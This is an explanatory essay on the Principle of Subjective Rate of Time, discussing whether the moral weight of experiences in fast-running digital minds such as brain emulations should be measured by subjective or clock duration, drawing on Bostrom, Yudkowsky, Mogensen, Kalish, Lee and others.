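# The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: how to count duration for digital minds that run fast

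## What the principle says

The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time is a proposal in ethics about how to measure the length of an experience when the mind having it runs faster or slower than a human brain. According to the principle, the time that passes for that mind matters morally, rather than the time that passes on the clock. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that circulated as a draft in 2011 and was published in a Cambridge handbook in 2014. The question rarely comes up among humans because their brains all run at about the same speed, so a clock measures a ten-minute headache equally well for everyone. A mind running on a computer may run at a different speed.

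### Emulations and the falling mug

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain the idea through whole brain emulation, or uploading, a hypothetical way of moving a mind from a brain to a computer. Technicians would scan a particular brain in enough detail to map its neurons and their connections, perhaps destroying the brain in the process. They would combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and run the result as a program. If all went well, the program would have the original brain's essential functional characteristics, and it could inhabit a virtual world or control a robot body.

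An emulation in this sense has the same internal causal workings as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the contrasting example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours, models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce known circuit dynamics, and the simulations that approach human scale rely on simplified biophysics.

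Now put such a program on a faster computer. It goes through the same steps as before, in less time. Suppose that the emulation is conscious, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky do for the sake of argument, and that it runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. Each thought and each sensation then takes a thousandth of the usual clock time, while events outside the computer keep their ordinary pace. If the emulation watches those events through a video camera, it gets through a thousand times as much seeing and thinking between one moment of the scene and the next as a person would, and the world looks slowed down by a factor of a thousand. Somebody drops a coffee mug. While the mug sinks towards the floor, the emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends off a few emails. One second on the clock is 1,000 seconds for the emulation, or about 17 minutes. (A real mug takes roughly 0.4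 seconds to fall from table height, which leaves between six and seven minutes for the newspaper.)

The slow motion depends on the camera. Put the same emulation in a virtual world sped up by the same factor, and mugs there fall at the normal rate, even though just as much goes on in its mind per clock second. What stays the same in the two cases is the ratio between the mind's pace and the clock's. Call this ratio the speed-up factor, *r*: the number of times faster a mind runs than a biological human brain. For an emulation sped up uniformly,

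subjective duration = *r* × objective duration.

Objective duration is the length of an experience as measured by a clock that travels with whoever has it. Andreas Mogensen adopts this wording in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) to keep the notion consistent with relativity. Subjective duration is how much time the experience takes up for the mind that has it. A human has *r* = 1, and an emulation on slow hardware could have an *r* below 1. If the speed changes partway through an experience, one applies the formula to each stretch separately and adds the results.

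Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. They note that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, around half a millionth of the speed of light. If *r* were a million, a subjective year would take about 31 clock seconds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times, given enough hardware. So if it matters whether we count subjective time or clock time, the choice could change the result by several orders of magnitude.

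### The principle and its condition

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year prison sentence for an emulation should mean clock years or subjective years, and whether a fast mind's pain is more urgent to relieve than a human's. They then offer the principle as an example of the kind of ethical claim that might bear on such questions. It applies only when the duration of an experience is of basic normative significance, meaning that duration matters in itself and not just because of something else it affects. In those cases, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

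The principle applies only where the duration of an experience matters in itself. Suppose a fast emulation has a headache and cannot answer the telephone until it passes. The caller has an interest in how long the headache lasts, but only because of the wait, which is measured on the caller's clock, so the principle does not apply to that interest. It does apply to how bad the headache is for the emulation, provided that longer headaches are worse in themselves. The principle does not imply that duration ever matters in itself, so somebody who thought that it never did could still accept the principle but would have no cases to apply it to.

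The verdict contains two claims, which Mogensen separates in an earlier working paper, *Welfare and felt duration* (2023). The first is that a pleasant or unpleasant experience makes more difference to someone's welfare if it is subjectively longer, with its intensity, its objective duration and everything else of value held fixed. The second is that an experience does not make more difference if it is objectively longer, with its subjective duration and the rest held fixed. Someone who thinks both kinds of duration matter could accept the first claim and reject the second. Mogensen also gives some credence to the view that neither kind matters fundamentally. Because the principle states flatly which duration counts, it seems to require both claims.

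Bostrom and Yudkowsky "formulate (but do not argue for)" the principle, and they don't think it follows from the two principles they defend earlier in the chapter. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they run on, such as silicon instead of neurons. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination says the same of two beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so an artificial mind has no less moral status because it was deliberately designed. Someone who accepts both principles will agree that an emulation's pain matters as much as a human's when the two pains are alike. But the principles don't settle whether a pain that lasts a thousandth as long by the clock is alike in the relevant way, or is only a thousandth as large.

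Bostrom and Yudkowsky find this gap unsurprising because our norms developed among beings whose subjective time hardly varies. Nobody had to decide whether "four years" meant calendar years or years as someone experiences them. In the chapter, they make a similar point about reproduction, where familiar rules assume that children take nine months to gestate and many years to grow up. A rule that works well under such conditions may become ambiguous or wrong when they no longer hold.

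Later discussions have often added little to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky said about the principle. *The subject in subjective time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writing on the topic for tending simply to state that subjective time is what we should care about, and very rarely discussing why.

### A faster mind and a distorted sense of time

The principle concerns changes in the rate of subjective time, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish from distorted perceptions of time. Someone may believe that it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, or a stimulant may make a person's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. They argue that the rate of subjective time has not changed in either case. The basic computations in a brain on cocaine probably run at about their usual speed. The drug more likely makes the brain jump from one thought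 to the next more quickly, so that the person has more distinct thoughts and spends less subjective time on each.

On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account, *r* measures the speed of the underlying processing, and a faster computer raises that speed for everything in the mind at once. If subjective duration were a count of thoughts, the drug user really would live through more of it.

Judged duration is how long a subject believes an experience lasted. Felt duration is how long the experience feels while it is happening, whatever the subject believes about its length. Mogensen illustrates the difference with someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and after that the pain lasts no more than five. This mistake does not make the person any better off. So if anything subjective about duration matters to welfare, it must be part of the experience rather than a belief about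 it.

The psychological evidence, though thin, suggests that the two are separate. Mogensen cites experiments by Droit-Volet, Wearden and others in which people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone had lasted, for tones of up to half a minute. The researchers did find a relationship for longer durations. Schukraft's study of animal welfare, *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), mentions an experiment with a tedious number-circling task. Bored subjects reported that the time went slowly, but they estimated its length as accurately as subjects who were not bored.

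Felt duration is hard to apply to an emulation. When people report that time is dragging or flying, they are comparing an experience with what is normal for them. An emulation that always runs at *r* = 1,000 has its own normal, so, as Mogensen observes, time would presumably seem to it to pass neither quickly nor slowly. Mogensen therefore compares minds by finding the psychological variables whose changes make a single person feel that time is passing unusually fast or slowly, and then asking whether the normal values of those variables differ from one kind of mind to another. There may be several such variables, and they may not all matter equally to welfare.

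The subjective length of a long experience can be the sum of the subjective lengths of its parts, so it would also be wrong to equate it with the impression the experience leaves when the subject takes it in as a whole. Mogensen imagines a mind that can remember nothing from as little as a second ago and is sometimes in pain for one minute, sometimes for two. It cannot tell the difference, but the two minutes are surely worse, and a defender of subjective duration can agree because the parts add up to more. Even ordinary people, on the usual view, directly experience only a very short stretch of time at once, probably less than a second.

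A single pain can have four different durations. Suppose an emulation running at *r* = 1,000 has a pain that lasts 0.6 seconds by the clock. Its subjective duration is 600 seconds, or ten minutes. Its judged duration might be eight minutes, if the emulation underestimates it. Its felt duration depends on which theory of felt duration is right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not use the term "felt duration". They also do not explain what subjective duration consists in beyond the speed of computation, and Mogensen's criticism of the subjective-duration view starts from that question.

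### One pain on two measures

The same numbers show how far apart the rival views are. A human is in pain for ten minutes. An emulation of the same person goes through the same pain, moment for moment and at the same intensity, at *r* = 1,000. Putting figures on the comparison requires the extra assumption that a steady pain is bad in proportion to its duration, since the principle only settles which duration to use.

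| | Human (*r* = 1) | Emulation (*r* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective duration | 600 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Subjective duration | 600 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Total badness, subjective-duration view | 1 | 1 |
| Badness per clock second, subjective-duration view | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total badness, objective-duration view | 1 | 0.001 |
| Badness per clock second, objective-duration view | 1 | 1 |

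(All badness figures are relative to the human's.)

On the subjective-duration view, the emulation's pain is as bad as the human's ten minutes of pain. Because it lasts only 0.6 seconds by the clock, it is 1,000 times worse per clock second. On the objective-duration view, the emulation's pain is no worse per clock second than the human's, so in total it is a thousandth as bad, about as bad as 0.6 seconds of pain would be for a human.

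If both pains instead last ten minutes by the clock, an emulation running at *r* = 1,000 experiences 600,000 subjective seconds of pain, or nearly seven days. Its pain is a thousand times as bad as the human's if subjective time counts, and equally bad if clock time counts. The two views differ by a factor of *r* whether the pains are equal in clock time or in subjective time, so they agree when *r* = 1.

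### Speed and moral status

The principle does not give a fast emulation higher moral status than a human. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, under which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that we may or may not do certain things to it for its own sake. The principle also gives a subjective second of the emulation's pain no more weight than a second of the human's, but the emulation experiences more subjective seconds in a day.

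Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a super-beneficiary, which is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, from a super-patient, which has superhuman moral status. They treat speed as a way to become a super-beneficiary. A digital mind that experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year has more life to enjoy, and its hardware can be the only reason. Schukraft, writing about animals, likewise sees no interesting connection between the rate of subjective experience and self-awareness, autonomy, sociability or most of the other traits that might plausibly ground moral status.

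In July 2020 a commenter on Schukraft's study, posting as MichaelStJules, warned that giving faster minds a higher moral status as well would count their speed twice. If we add up an individual's welfare over subjective time, the total already includes its extra subjective moments, and giving it more inherent weight for having them counts them again. With *r* = 1,000 and a status multiplier of 1,000, a pain lasting one clock second would come out a million times as bad as one clock second of the same pain for a human. The commenter advised replacing objective time with subjective time and changing nothing else in the calculation. Schukraft agreed about moral status, but saw no harm in saying that a faster animal has a greater capacity for welfare over its lifetime, because if two species live equally long by the clock, the faster one has more welfare at stake.

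## The case for counting subjective duration

Bostrom and Yudkowsky stated the principle without arguing for it, but others have argued for it. Most of these arguments start with a mind that has the same experiences at two different speeds.

### Replaying a life

Mogensen's article presents the argument that many people find most persuasive in order to reject it. A woman called Simone has nanoprobes throughout her nervous system that record her neural activity down to the molecular level from birth to death. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate all of that activity on a computer. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of, so each run of the simulation creates a new person who has exactly Simone's experiences. The runs differ only in the hardware's clock speed, so some finish in less than an hour while others take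 decades.

Suppose that Simone lived for 80 years and that the fastest run takes one hour, a speed-up factor of about 700,000. On the objective-duration view, this copy's entire life contains only about as much pleasure and pain as an average hour of Simone's. That is hard to believe, because the copy goes through the same childhood, illnesses and friendships without feeling that any of it is hurried.

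The argument's first premise is that the phenomenal component of lifetime welfare, the part that depends only on how a person's experiences feel, is the same for Simone and all of her copies. The second is that subjective duration best explains this, since it is equal in every run while objective duration varies enormously. Mogensen grants that the second premise is plausible if the first is true, but argues against the first.

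Other writers have asserted something close to the first premise. Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, takes as an axiom that two lives are hedonically equal if they contain the same inner stream of experience, even at different external rates. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) relies on the more general principle that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. Ten minutes of pain would then be no worse than five if time seemed to pass twice as quickly during the ten.

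In the draft paper *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) asks you to choose how to undergo an hour of constant pain, either with your brain running normally or with all of its processing sped up by a factor of two. The pain is equally intense in both cases. Lee thinks common sense favours the normal hour, because the sped-up hour would be subjectively just like two hours of pain. Lee also thinks a subjectively shorter pain is in this respect preferable, even if it is considerably longer by the clock.

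One reason to accept that all of Simone's copies fare equally well is that their experiences are subjectively indistinguishable. Someone in the sixth minute of a pain may be unable to tell her situation from that of someone who has been in pain for one minute and falsely remembers five more. The six-minute pain is still clearly worse, and the two would have been easy to tell apart during its first five minutes, so the comparison has to cover every moment. Mogensen therefore defines two experiences as indistinguishable if at no point in either can the subject know, from how things feel at that point, that her experience has a feature the other lacks at the same point.

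But the runs have different lengths, so we have to decide which points count as "the same". We could match the lives by objective time, starting identical clocks at the beginning of each life and comparing the lives whenever the clocks agree. Ten minutes in, Simone is a newborn baby and the fastest copy is 13 years old, so their experiences are easy to distinguish. If we match the lives by subjective time instead, they agree perfectly. But each method assumes that the kind of time it uses is the kind that matters.

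A defender might try to stay neutral by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if *some* one-to-one mapping between their moments makes them match. Mogensen offers a counterexample in which a mind that remembers only the last few milliseconds feels a pain of constant intensity, for one second in one case and two seconds in the other. The function *f*(*t*) = 2*t* pairs every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, so the state at 0.3 seconds goes with the state at 0.6 seconds. Every pair matches, so the pains are indistinguishable on this definition. If indistinguishable pains are equally bad, then two seconds of this pain are no worse than one. Mogensen concludes that the definition and the claim about equal badness cannot both be right.

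Lee had already used a mapping of this kind, from moment *t* of a five-minute pain to moment 3*t* of a fifteen-minute pain, but drew a different conclusion from it. Lee believes that a stretch of experience has no felt character beyond that of the brief experiences that make it up, and that we do not feel clock time itself. Lee concludes that the two pains do not differ intrinsically as experiences, and admits that this may leave our preference for shorter pains without a foundation.

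### "Twice as long" for a mind made of steps

Mogensen's counterexample involves a mind whose experience is continuous. Neither Mogensen nor Lee applies it to a mind made of computational steps, as Simone's copies are, so the following analysis is not theirs. Suppose that a mind executes 1,000 steps per second and is in the same pain at every step. There are two ways to make a one-second pain last two seconds.

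| | Steps | Steps per second | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| Twice the steps | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 seconds |
| Same steps at half speed | 1,000 | 500 | 2 seconds |

If the mind goes through twice the steps, the pain is surely worse, and a defender of subjective duration will agree because its subjective duration has doubled. But 1,000 steps can't be paired one-to-one with 2,000. The function *f*(*t*) = 2*t* works on a continuous mind because one continuous second contains as many instants as two seconds do, which is not true of steps. If the mind goes through the same steps at half speed, the steps do pair off. But the two sides disagree about whether that pain is any worse, so Mogensen can't use this case as a counterexample.

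So I don't think the counterexample carries over to Simone's copies.

However, counting steps doesn't work for a continuous mind, and it can mislead even for digital ones. A programmer could simulate the same second of brain activity in 1,000 coarse steps or 2,000 fine ones, and nobody would infer that the finer simulation hurts twice as much. Simone's copies avoid this problem only because every run performs the same computations. A mind with almost no memory also couldn't tell whether its pain took 1,000 steps or 2,000. The first premise therefore rests on the sameness of the computation rather than on the subject's inability to notice a difference.

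The defender also has to say that a step contains no more pain when it takes longer. Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, shows why this is awkward. If a game of Asteroids and the player's brain both slow down by half, the total pleasure should stay the same, yet the player is enjoying the game at twice as many moments. If time comes in tiny indivisible units, the problem is worse, because the slow game contains twice as many of them. Pruss then supposes that the brain has an internal clock and that only its ticks are pleasurable, but each tick also lasts twice as long in a slowed brain. The only solution Pruss sees is to deny that anyone feels pleasure at an instant. Pleasure would instead require a whole transition between states, and both games have the same number of transitions.

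### The same computation at a different speed

Some people have argued that the value of a computation doesn't depend on its speed. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, started a discussion of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's passage on an online forum for utilitarians called Felicifia. Pablo Stafforini joined in March 2012 and suggested that hedonistic utilitarians should care only about which computation a machine carries out. A faster computer runs the same program, so the experience contains the same amount of pain in less time. (Stafforini wrote that changing the speed would change the experience's subjective duration, but in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's usage it changes the objective duration and leaves the subjective duration the same.) Tomasik agreed that if the "happiness algorithm" takes 20 steps, running them matters equally however fast the computer is.

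The Turing machine, the standard abstract model of computation, seems to support this, because it specifies which configuration follows which but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is essentially a computation of this kind, elapsed time might seem to make no difference to its experiences or their value. Mogensen replies that the model's omission of time doesn't show that time is irrelevant to minds. Critics of computational theories of mind have long objected that such models leave time out, and defenders usually answer by adding assumptions about how long the brain needs for each operation. Conscious experience also unfolds in time, so Mogensen presumes that a model of its basis is incomplete if it leaves time out.

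*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates how strange the timeless picture can become with a computation that is paused halfway through an experience and resumed 1,000 years later. Does the experience stretch across the millennium, or does the subject feel nothing in between? The paper also reports a proposal by O'Ritchie and Klein to make correct timing part of the computing task itself, which would keep the idea that minds are computational. That proposal need not count against Stafforini and Tomasik. If what matters is how a mind's processes are timed relative to one another and to its inputs, speeding up everything together preserves that timing.

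In an online exchange with Mogensen, Michael St. Jules tried to make the case without appealing to computation. He imagined two identical brains undergoing the same physical events, but in one of them signals travel twice as fast and neurons wait half as long between firings, so the events take half the time. He thought any plausible theory should give the two brains' experiences the same hedonic value. Mogensen replied that the same objection applies to any model that lists a brain's states but leaves out their duration. St. Jules then asked what important observation about consciousness such a model fails to explain. Mogensen named only the fact that experience unfolds in time, and granted that one might doubt whether this matters ethically.

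Mogensen also clarified in the exchange that the objection removes one reason for thinking the two brains' experiences equal in value and was never meant to show that they differ. Someone who finds their equality obvious without any model can still believe it, but others have been given no further reason to. St. Jules also limited the claim to hedonic value. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, such as marriage or children, living through the same years at twice the subjective rate need not make a person's preferences twice as important.

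Another participant in the online discussion of Mogensen's paper pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between bursts of activity without slowing the signals themselves. A pause seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. *Consciousness in transitions* (Pruss 2017) describes processors in the same way. For example, a chip might compute for 0.2 nanoseconds in every one-nanosecond cycle. At half the clock speed, the cycle lasts two nanoseconds, but the chip still computes for only 0.2 of them. If the emulation is conscious only while the chip is computing, both runs contain the same amount of experience in objective time, so they must have equal value even on the objective-duration view.

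This argument helps with only some of Simone's copies. At five times the original clock speed, the chip has no pauses left, so any further gain requires faster circuits, which also shorten the time spent computing. The argument also doesn't support counting subjective duration as such, because it relies entirely on clock time spent in experience.

### The analogy with intensity

Schukraft treats the quality of an experience, such as how bad a pain is, as the product of its intensity and its duration, and argues for subjective duration by comparing the two. The same electric shock may hurt one subject more than another, and what matters morally is how much it hurts, not how strong the current is. If we measure intensity from the subject's point of view, we seem to have no reason to measure duration by the clock.

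Mogensen answered this argument online with the example of a hot stove. When someone touches the stove, we care about how intense the burning sensation is rather than how hot the stove is, and about how long the sensation lasts rather than how long the hand stays on the stove. But a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts. To use the analogy to support subjective duration, Schukraft would need a further contrast between how intense a sensation is and how intense it seems, and Mogensen doubts that this contrast makes sense.

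The answer seems right, though limited. The analogy shows that the pain matters rather than its cause, which both sides already accept, but it doesn't show how to measure the pain's length. *The subject in subjective time*, by Devin Kalish, raises two other objections to the analogy. It ignores the idea that duration measures how much of an experience there is, and it seems irrelevant to any theory of welfare other than hedonism.

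### Decades in an arcade

Kalish asks the reader to imagine having lived as a fast mind. Someone takes a headset off you, and you remember that you are in an arcade. Your whole life until then, with all its relationships, joys and pains, was a game that took a few minutes, and everyone around you treats it as a few minutes' entertainment. Could you agree that it counted for no more than that? If the game fit 40 years into five minutes, the objective-duration view would give its pleasures and pains the weight of five ordinary minutes.

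Kalish compares three games to isolate what bothers us. All three take equally long by the clock and feel equally good on average. In game A, your brain runs faster and you live through decades. Game B is an ordinary game played at normal speed. In game C, the machine implants memories of decades you never lived, so you leave in the same state of mind as after game A. Game A seems to matter far more to your welfare than the other two, and Kalish thinks this would still be true if you had known all along that it was a game and had shared it with people you love.

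Part of this reaction may have little to do with duration. Decades of simulated life contain friendships and achievements that a five-minute game cannot include, and many theories of welfare value those for their own sake. Kalish's other example avoids this difficulty. He could not bring himself to accept half a second of agony that lasted a million subjective years in order to avoid one second of the same agony at normal speed. On the objective-duration view, the half second is the better choice.

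Kalish admits that the intuition is hard to justify. Someone who measures duration by the clock agrees that every moment of game A occurred and how good or bad each one was, but disagrees about how much the moments add up to. A player's later sense that decades have passed seems to be weak support, because it looks like the false memories in game C. We also don't normally let memory settle such questions. For example, a patient facing surgery without anaesthetic would take little comfort from a drug that later erased the memory of the agony. Kalish thinks that anticipating an experience doesn't help either, because we would still need to know why it is prudent to care about subjective time. He therefore asks what subjective time consists in, and defends the view that it is the speed of certain thoughts.

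### Relativity and proper time

According to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how long an event lasts. A Felicifia member posting as DanielLC argued in 2011 that this favours counting subjective duration. An AI might run faster than a human according to one observer and slower according to another, so totals based on objective time depend on the observer, but everyone would agree on the subjective total.

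Observers in relative motion can disagree about whether an emulation thinks faster or slower than humans. Suppose an emulation with *r* = 1.2 is on a spaceship that passes Earth at 80% of the speed of light. Measured from Earth, everything on board runs at 60% of its usual rate, so the emulation appears to think at only 0.72 times human speed. Measured from the ship, people on Earth are slowed instead, and the emulation thinks twice as fast as they do. If it has a headache for six minutes by the ship's clock, the headache lasts ten minutes by clocks on Earth. Its subjective duration is 7.2 minutes for both sets of observers.

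Mogensen, with help from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, replies that the problem disappears if objective duration is the reading of a clock that travels with the subject. Physicists call that reading proper time, and all observers agree on it. People on Earth measure the headache as ten minutes by their own clocks, but they agree that its proper time is six minutes, so the objective-duration view also gives everyone the same totals.

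Kalish distinguishes proper time from subjective time, although both belong to the sufferer's point of view. Proper time measures the path an object takes through space and time, and does so in the same way for a stone as for a mind, so an emulation's speed-up factor doesn't affect it. Motion alone also doesn't make subjective and objective duration diverge. A human passenger's brain slows down, as measured from Earth, by exactly as much as the clock beside it, so the passenger still has *r* = 1.

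## The case against: what subjective duration could be

Mogensen's main argument starts from the premise that we must say what subjective duration is before we can say whether it matters. He takes two theories of what makes time feel slow or fast and asks whether we would care about the property each one identifies if we hadn't been told it was felt duration. He finds both theories attractive as psychology but concludes that we wouldn't care about either property.

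Mogensen thinks it would be a mistake here to trust a strong intuition over a theory, as we normally might, because hardly anyone clearly understands felt duration. The psychologist John Wearden and colleagues suspect that many people who report that time flew only inferred this at the end, when they noticed it was later than they thought, without having felt time go quickly.

One objection is that the same test would make pain look unimportant, since a toothache described purely as neurons firing doesn't move us either. Mogensen replies that only about half of philosophers believe pain is just neural activity, whereas a theory that explains felt duration by the speed of conscious thought already describes it in terms of experience. In the working paper he adds that we know well what pain is like, so we can keep our opinion of it whatever neuroscientists find. Kalish, who defends subjective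 duration, finds this reply subtle but effective.

Mogensen has no proof that a better theory doesn't exist, and says he is "throwing down the gauntlet" to anyone who thinks one does. The working paper also offers no positive argument for the objective-duration view, though he thinks that view is more plausible than it first appears. He thinks it possible that neither subjective nor objective duration matters fundamentally, in which case longer pains must be worse because of a deeper property that usually accompanies length.

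### Thoughts that outrun the world

Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, and the philosopher Ian Phillips (2013) both explain felt duration by the speed of thought. On both accounts, we notice how our thoughts are timed relative to events around us, and an event feels long if more thinking than usual fits between its start and end. Phillips seems to suppose that we are directly aware of our thoughts speeding up, while Arstila holds that we notice it indirectly, from how often we can shift attention or start a new action.

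The best evidence comes from survivors of life-threatening danger. Noyes and Kletti interviewed such survivors in the 1970s, and a majority reported that their thoughts had sped up. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Arstila accepts the reports of faster thinking as accurate, partly because people in such emergencies often carry out complicated sequences of actions that save their lives.

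*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) tested whether fear also makes people see faster. Volunteers were dropped backwards from a tower into a net, a fall of 31 metres that took 2.49 seconds. Each wore a wrist display on which a number alternated with its negative image. People can read the number when the images alternate slowly, but above a threshold rate the two blend into a blank field. The researchers measured each person's threshold on the ground, then set the display slightly faster. If people really saw in slow motion during the fall, they should have been able to read the number.

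The fall did not speed up volunteers' vision. Seven of them had used a stopwatch to time an imagined fall after watching someone else's, and they timed their own from memory after landing. Their average rose 36%, from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds. If vision had sped up by as much, volunteers would have read about 79% of the digits correctly, but they did much worse, and no better than people who took the test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that frightening events seem longer afterwards because they leave richer memories. The stopwatch estimates were made after the fall, so they measure judged duration, and they come from only seven people. *The mind's clock in sport*, a review of time perception among athletes, reports a similar pattern in novice skydivers. Those who were more frightened later thought the jump had lasted longer, while those who were more excited thought it had been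 shorter.

The result is consistent with Arstila and Phillips's view. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley 2014) lists four things that extreme stress might do: make the senses record more, make the brain sample more of what they record, make it process those samples faster, or make memory store more. Arstila and Phillips reject the explanations based on the senses and on memory, and argue for faster processing. On their view, a falling person gets more time to think about each snapshot of the display but no more snapshots, so the number should stay unreadable.

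Suppose two people have the same pain, equally intense, for ten seconds by the clock, and one of them has racing thoughts throughout. Mogensen thinks it is clear that her pain is no worse just because her thoughts and memories move faster relative to events around her. He doesn't deny that attention, expectation and a tendency to imagine the worst can affect pain, but they plausibly do so by changing its intensity, which the comparison holds fixed. Nobody knows, moreover, whether a mind that shifts attention faster would spend more or less of its attention on the pain.

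Mogensen also worries that time can't be measured by thought because amounts of thought may have no unit. Psychologists sometimes measure working memory in "chunks", such as the number 1492 or the word "apple", which a person handles as one item, but they have no precise definition of a chunk. This may not matter much when comparing two humans, but he likens comparing very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The worry is weakest for an emulation of a human brain, which has the same thoughts as the human. If it runs a thousand times as fast, it has a thousand times as much thought per second, whatever the unit is.

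### Counting frames

A different theory ties felt duration to perception. Some psychologists think consciousness comes in separate frames, like a film, rather than in the continuous stream William James described. In steady light, a spinning disc can appear to turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in films, which suggests that vision samples the scene at intervals.

Mogensen also cites experiments by Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in which people watch a stream of vertical lines, some of them offset to one side. Two offsets in opposite directions cancel out in experience if they are less than about 450 milliseconds apart. When the researchers showed three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were 160 milliseconds apart. If the brain combined everything within a sliding window, the last two should have cancelled as well. The result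 makes more sense if the brain collects information for about 450 milliseconds, updates experience, and starts again.

Other researchers connect frames with the brain's alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second. People with slower rhythms are worse at telling successive stimuli apart, and Mioni and colleagues (2020) changed people's judgements of duration by speeding up or slowing down the rhythm with electrical stimulation. But an alpha cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, far less than 450. The working paper suggests that the brain may use several layers of frames at once, which would make it unclear which frames to count. The psychologist White reviewed the evidence for discrete frames and found it unpersuasive.

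Carla Merino-Rajme (2014) builds a theory of felt duration on such frames, which she calls quanta. Each quantum feels one unit long, and an event's felt length is the number of quanta we experience it as having. She thinks we estimate this number roughly, as we might guess how many people are in a room. Mogensen doubts that we are aware of the frames at all, and prefers to count them whether or not we notice them. A person whose frames sped up might instead notice unusually fine detail, such as the small turns a fly makes in the air.

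Mogensen objects to the view that a frame of pain is the basic unit from which longer pains are built, so that more frames mean more pain. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no frames to count. If we said that its pain contains no number of experiences, we couldn't compare its pains at all. If we counted every instant, one second would contain as many instants as eight hours. If we counted an unbroken stretch of consciousness as a single experience, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse than one second.

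He tries to explain in two ways why frames might matter. One explanation assumes that pain gets disproportionately worse as it becomes more intense. If badness is the square of intensity, a pain that alternates equally between 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. If a mind with slow frames averages out the peaks, a mind with faster frames suffers more from the alternating pain. However, nobody knows whether slow frames average pain in this way, and a steady pain would be no worse with faster frames.

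The other explanation applies to steady pains too. Perhaps we are conscious only in brief flashes, with gaps that we don't notice. If faster frames meant more flashes of the same length, pain would fill more of each second. But there is a limit to how much more it can fill. Let each conscious percept last *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds. Pain then normally fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time, and it can never fill more than all of it. So the most that faster frames can do is multiply the pain by

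(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

Nobody knows the real values of *x* and *y*. If, for illustration, *x* = 10 and *y* = 40, pain fills a fifth of each second, so no speed-up can make it more than five times as bad.

| Frames per second | Length of each percept | Pain in each clock second | Relative badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (normal) | 10 ms | 200 ms | 1 |
| 40 | 10 ms | 400 ms | 2 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 1,000 ms | 5 |
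| 20,000, no gaps left | 0.05 ms | 1,000 ms | 5 |
| 20,000, gaps and percepts shrink equally | 0.01 ms | 200 ms | 1 |

A mind running a million times faster could suffer a million times as much per clock second only if we were conscious for just a millionth of our waking lives. Mogensen also sees no reason to think that percepts keep their length when frames speed up. In a uniformly sped-up emulation they can't, because *x* shrinks by the same factor as *y*, so the speed-up makes no difference (the table's last row). Even if percepts did keep their length, the pain would be worse on this explanation because it filled more clock time, which supports measuring duration by the clock.

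Michael St. Jules replied in the discussion of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's online summary of the working paper. He pointed out that the ceiling depends on each percept lasting some length of time. If frames of pain were instantaneous, with gaps between them, we would count them instead of adding up their lengths. Twice as many frames would then mean twice as much pain, and there would be no ceiling because instants never fill up the available time. Measured by the clock, such a mind would suffer for zero seconds, which can't be right if it is in pain. Mogensen called the objection interesting, and his first thought was that it might belong with a more general oddity about things that measure zero without being nothing, such as possible events with a probability of zero.

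St. Jules's reply removes the ceiling only if experience consists of instants, and he conceded that even a neuron's firing takes time. The reply also leaves continuous minds hard to compare with minds whose experience consists of instants. He suggested there might be no fact of the matter about how to weigh the two against each other, though he might want to give continuous minds infinitely more weight.

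### Lee's doubts about felt length

Lee doubts that a long experience has a felt length at all. The draft describes two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly. Lee accepts that people could differ in this way. The natural explanation is that experience has an inner length, which Slowly gets through at twice Quickly's rate, but Lee argues that no such length exists.

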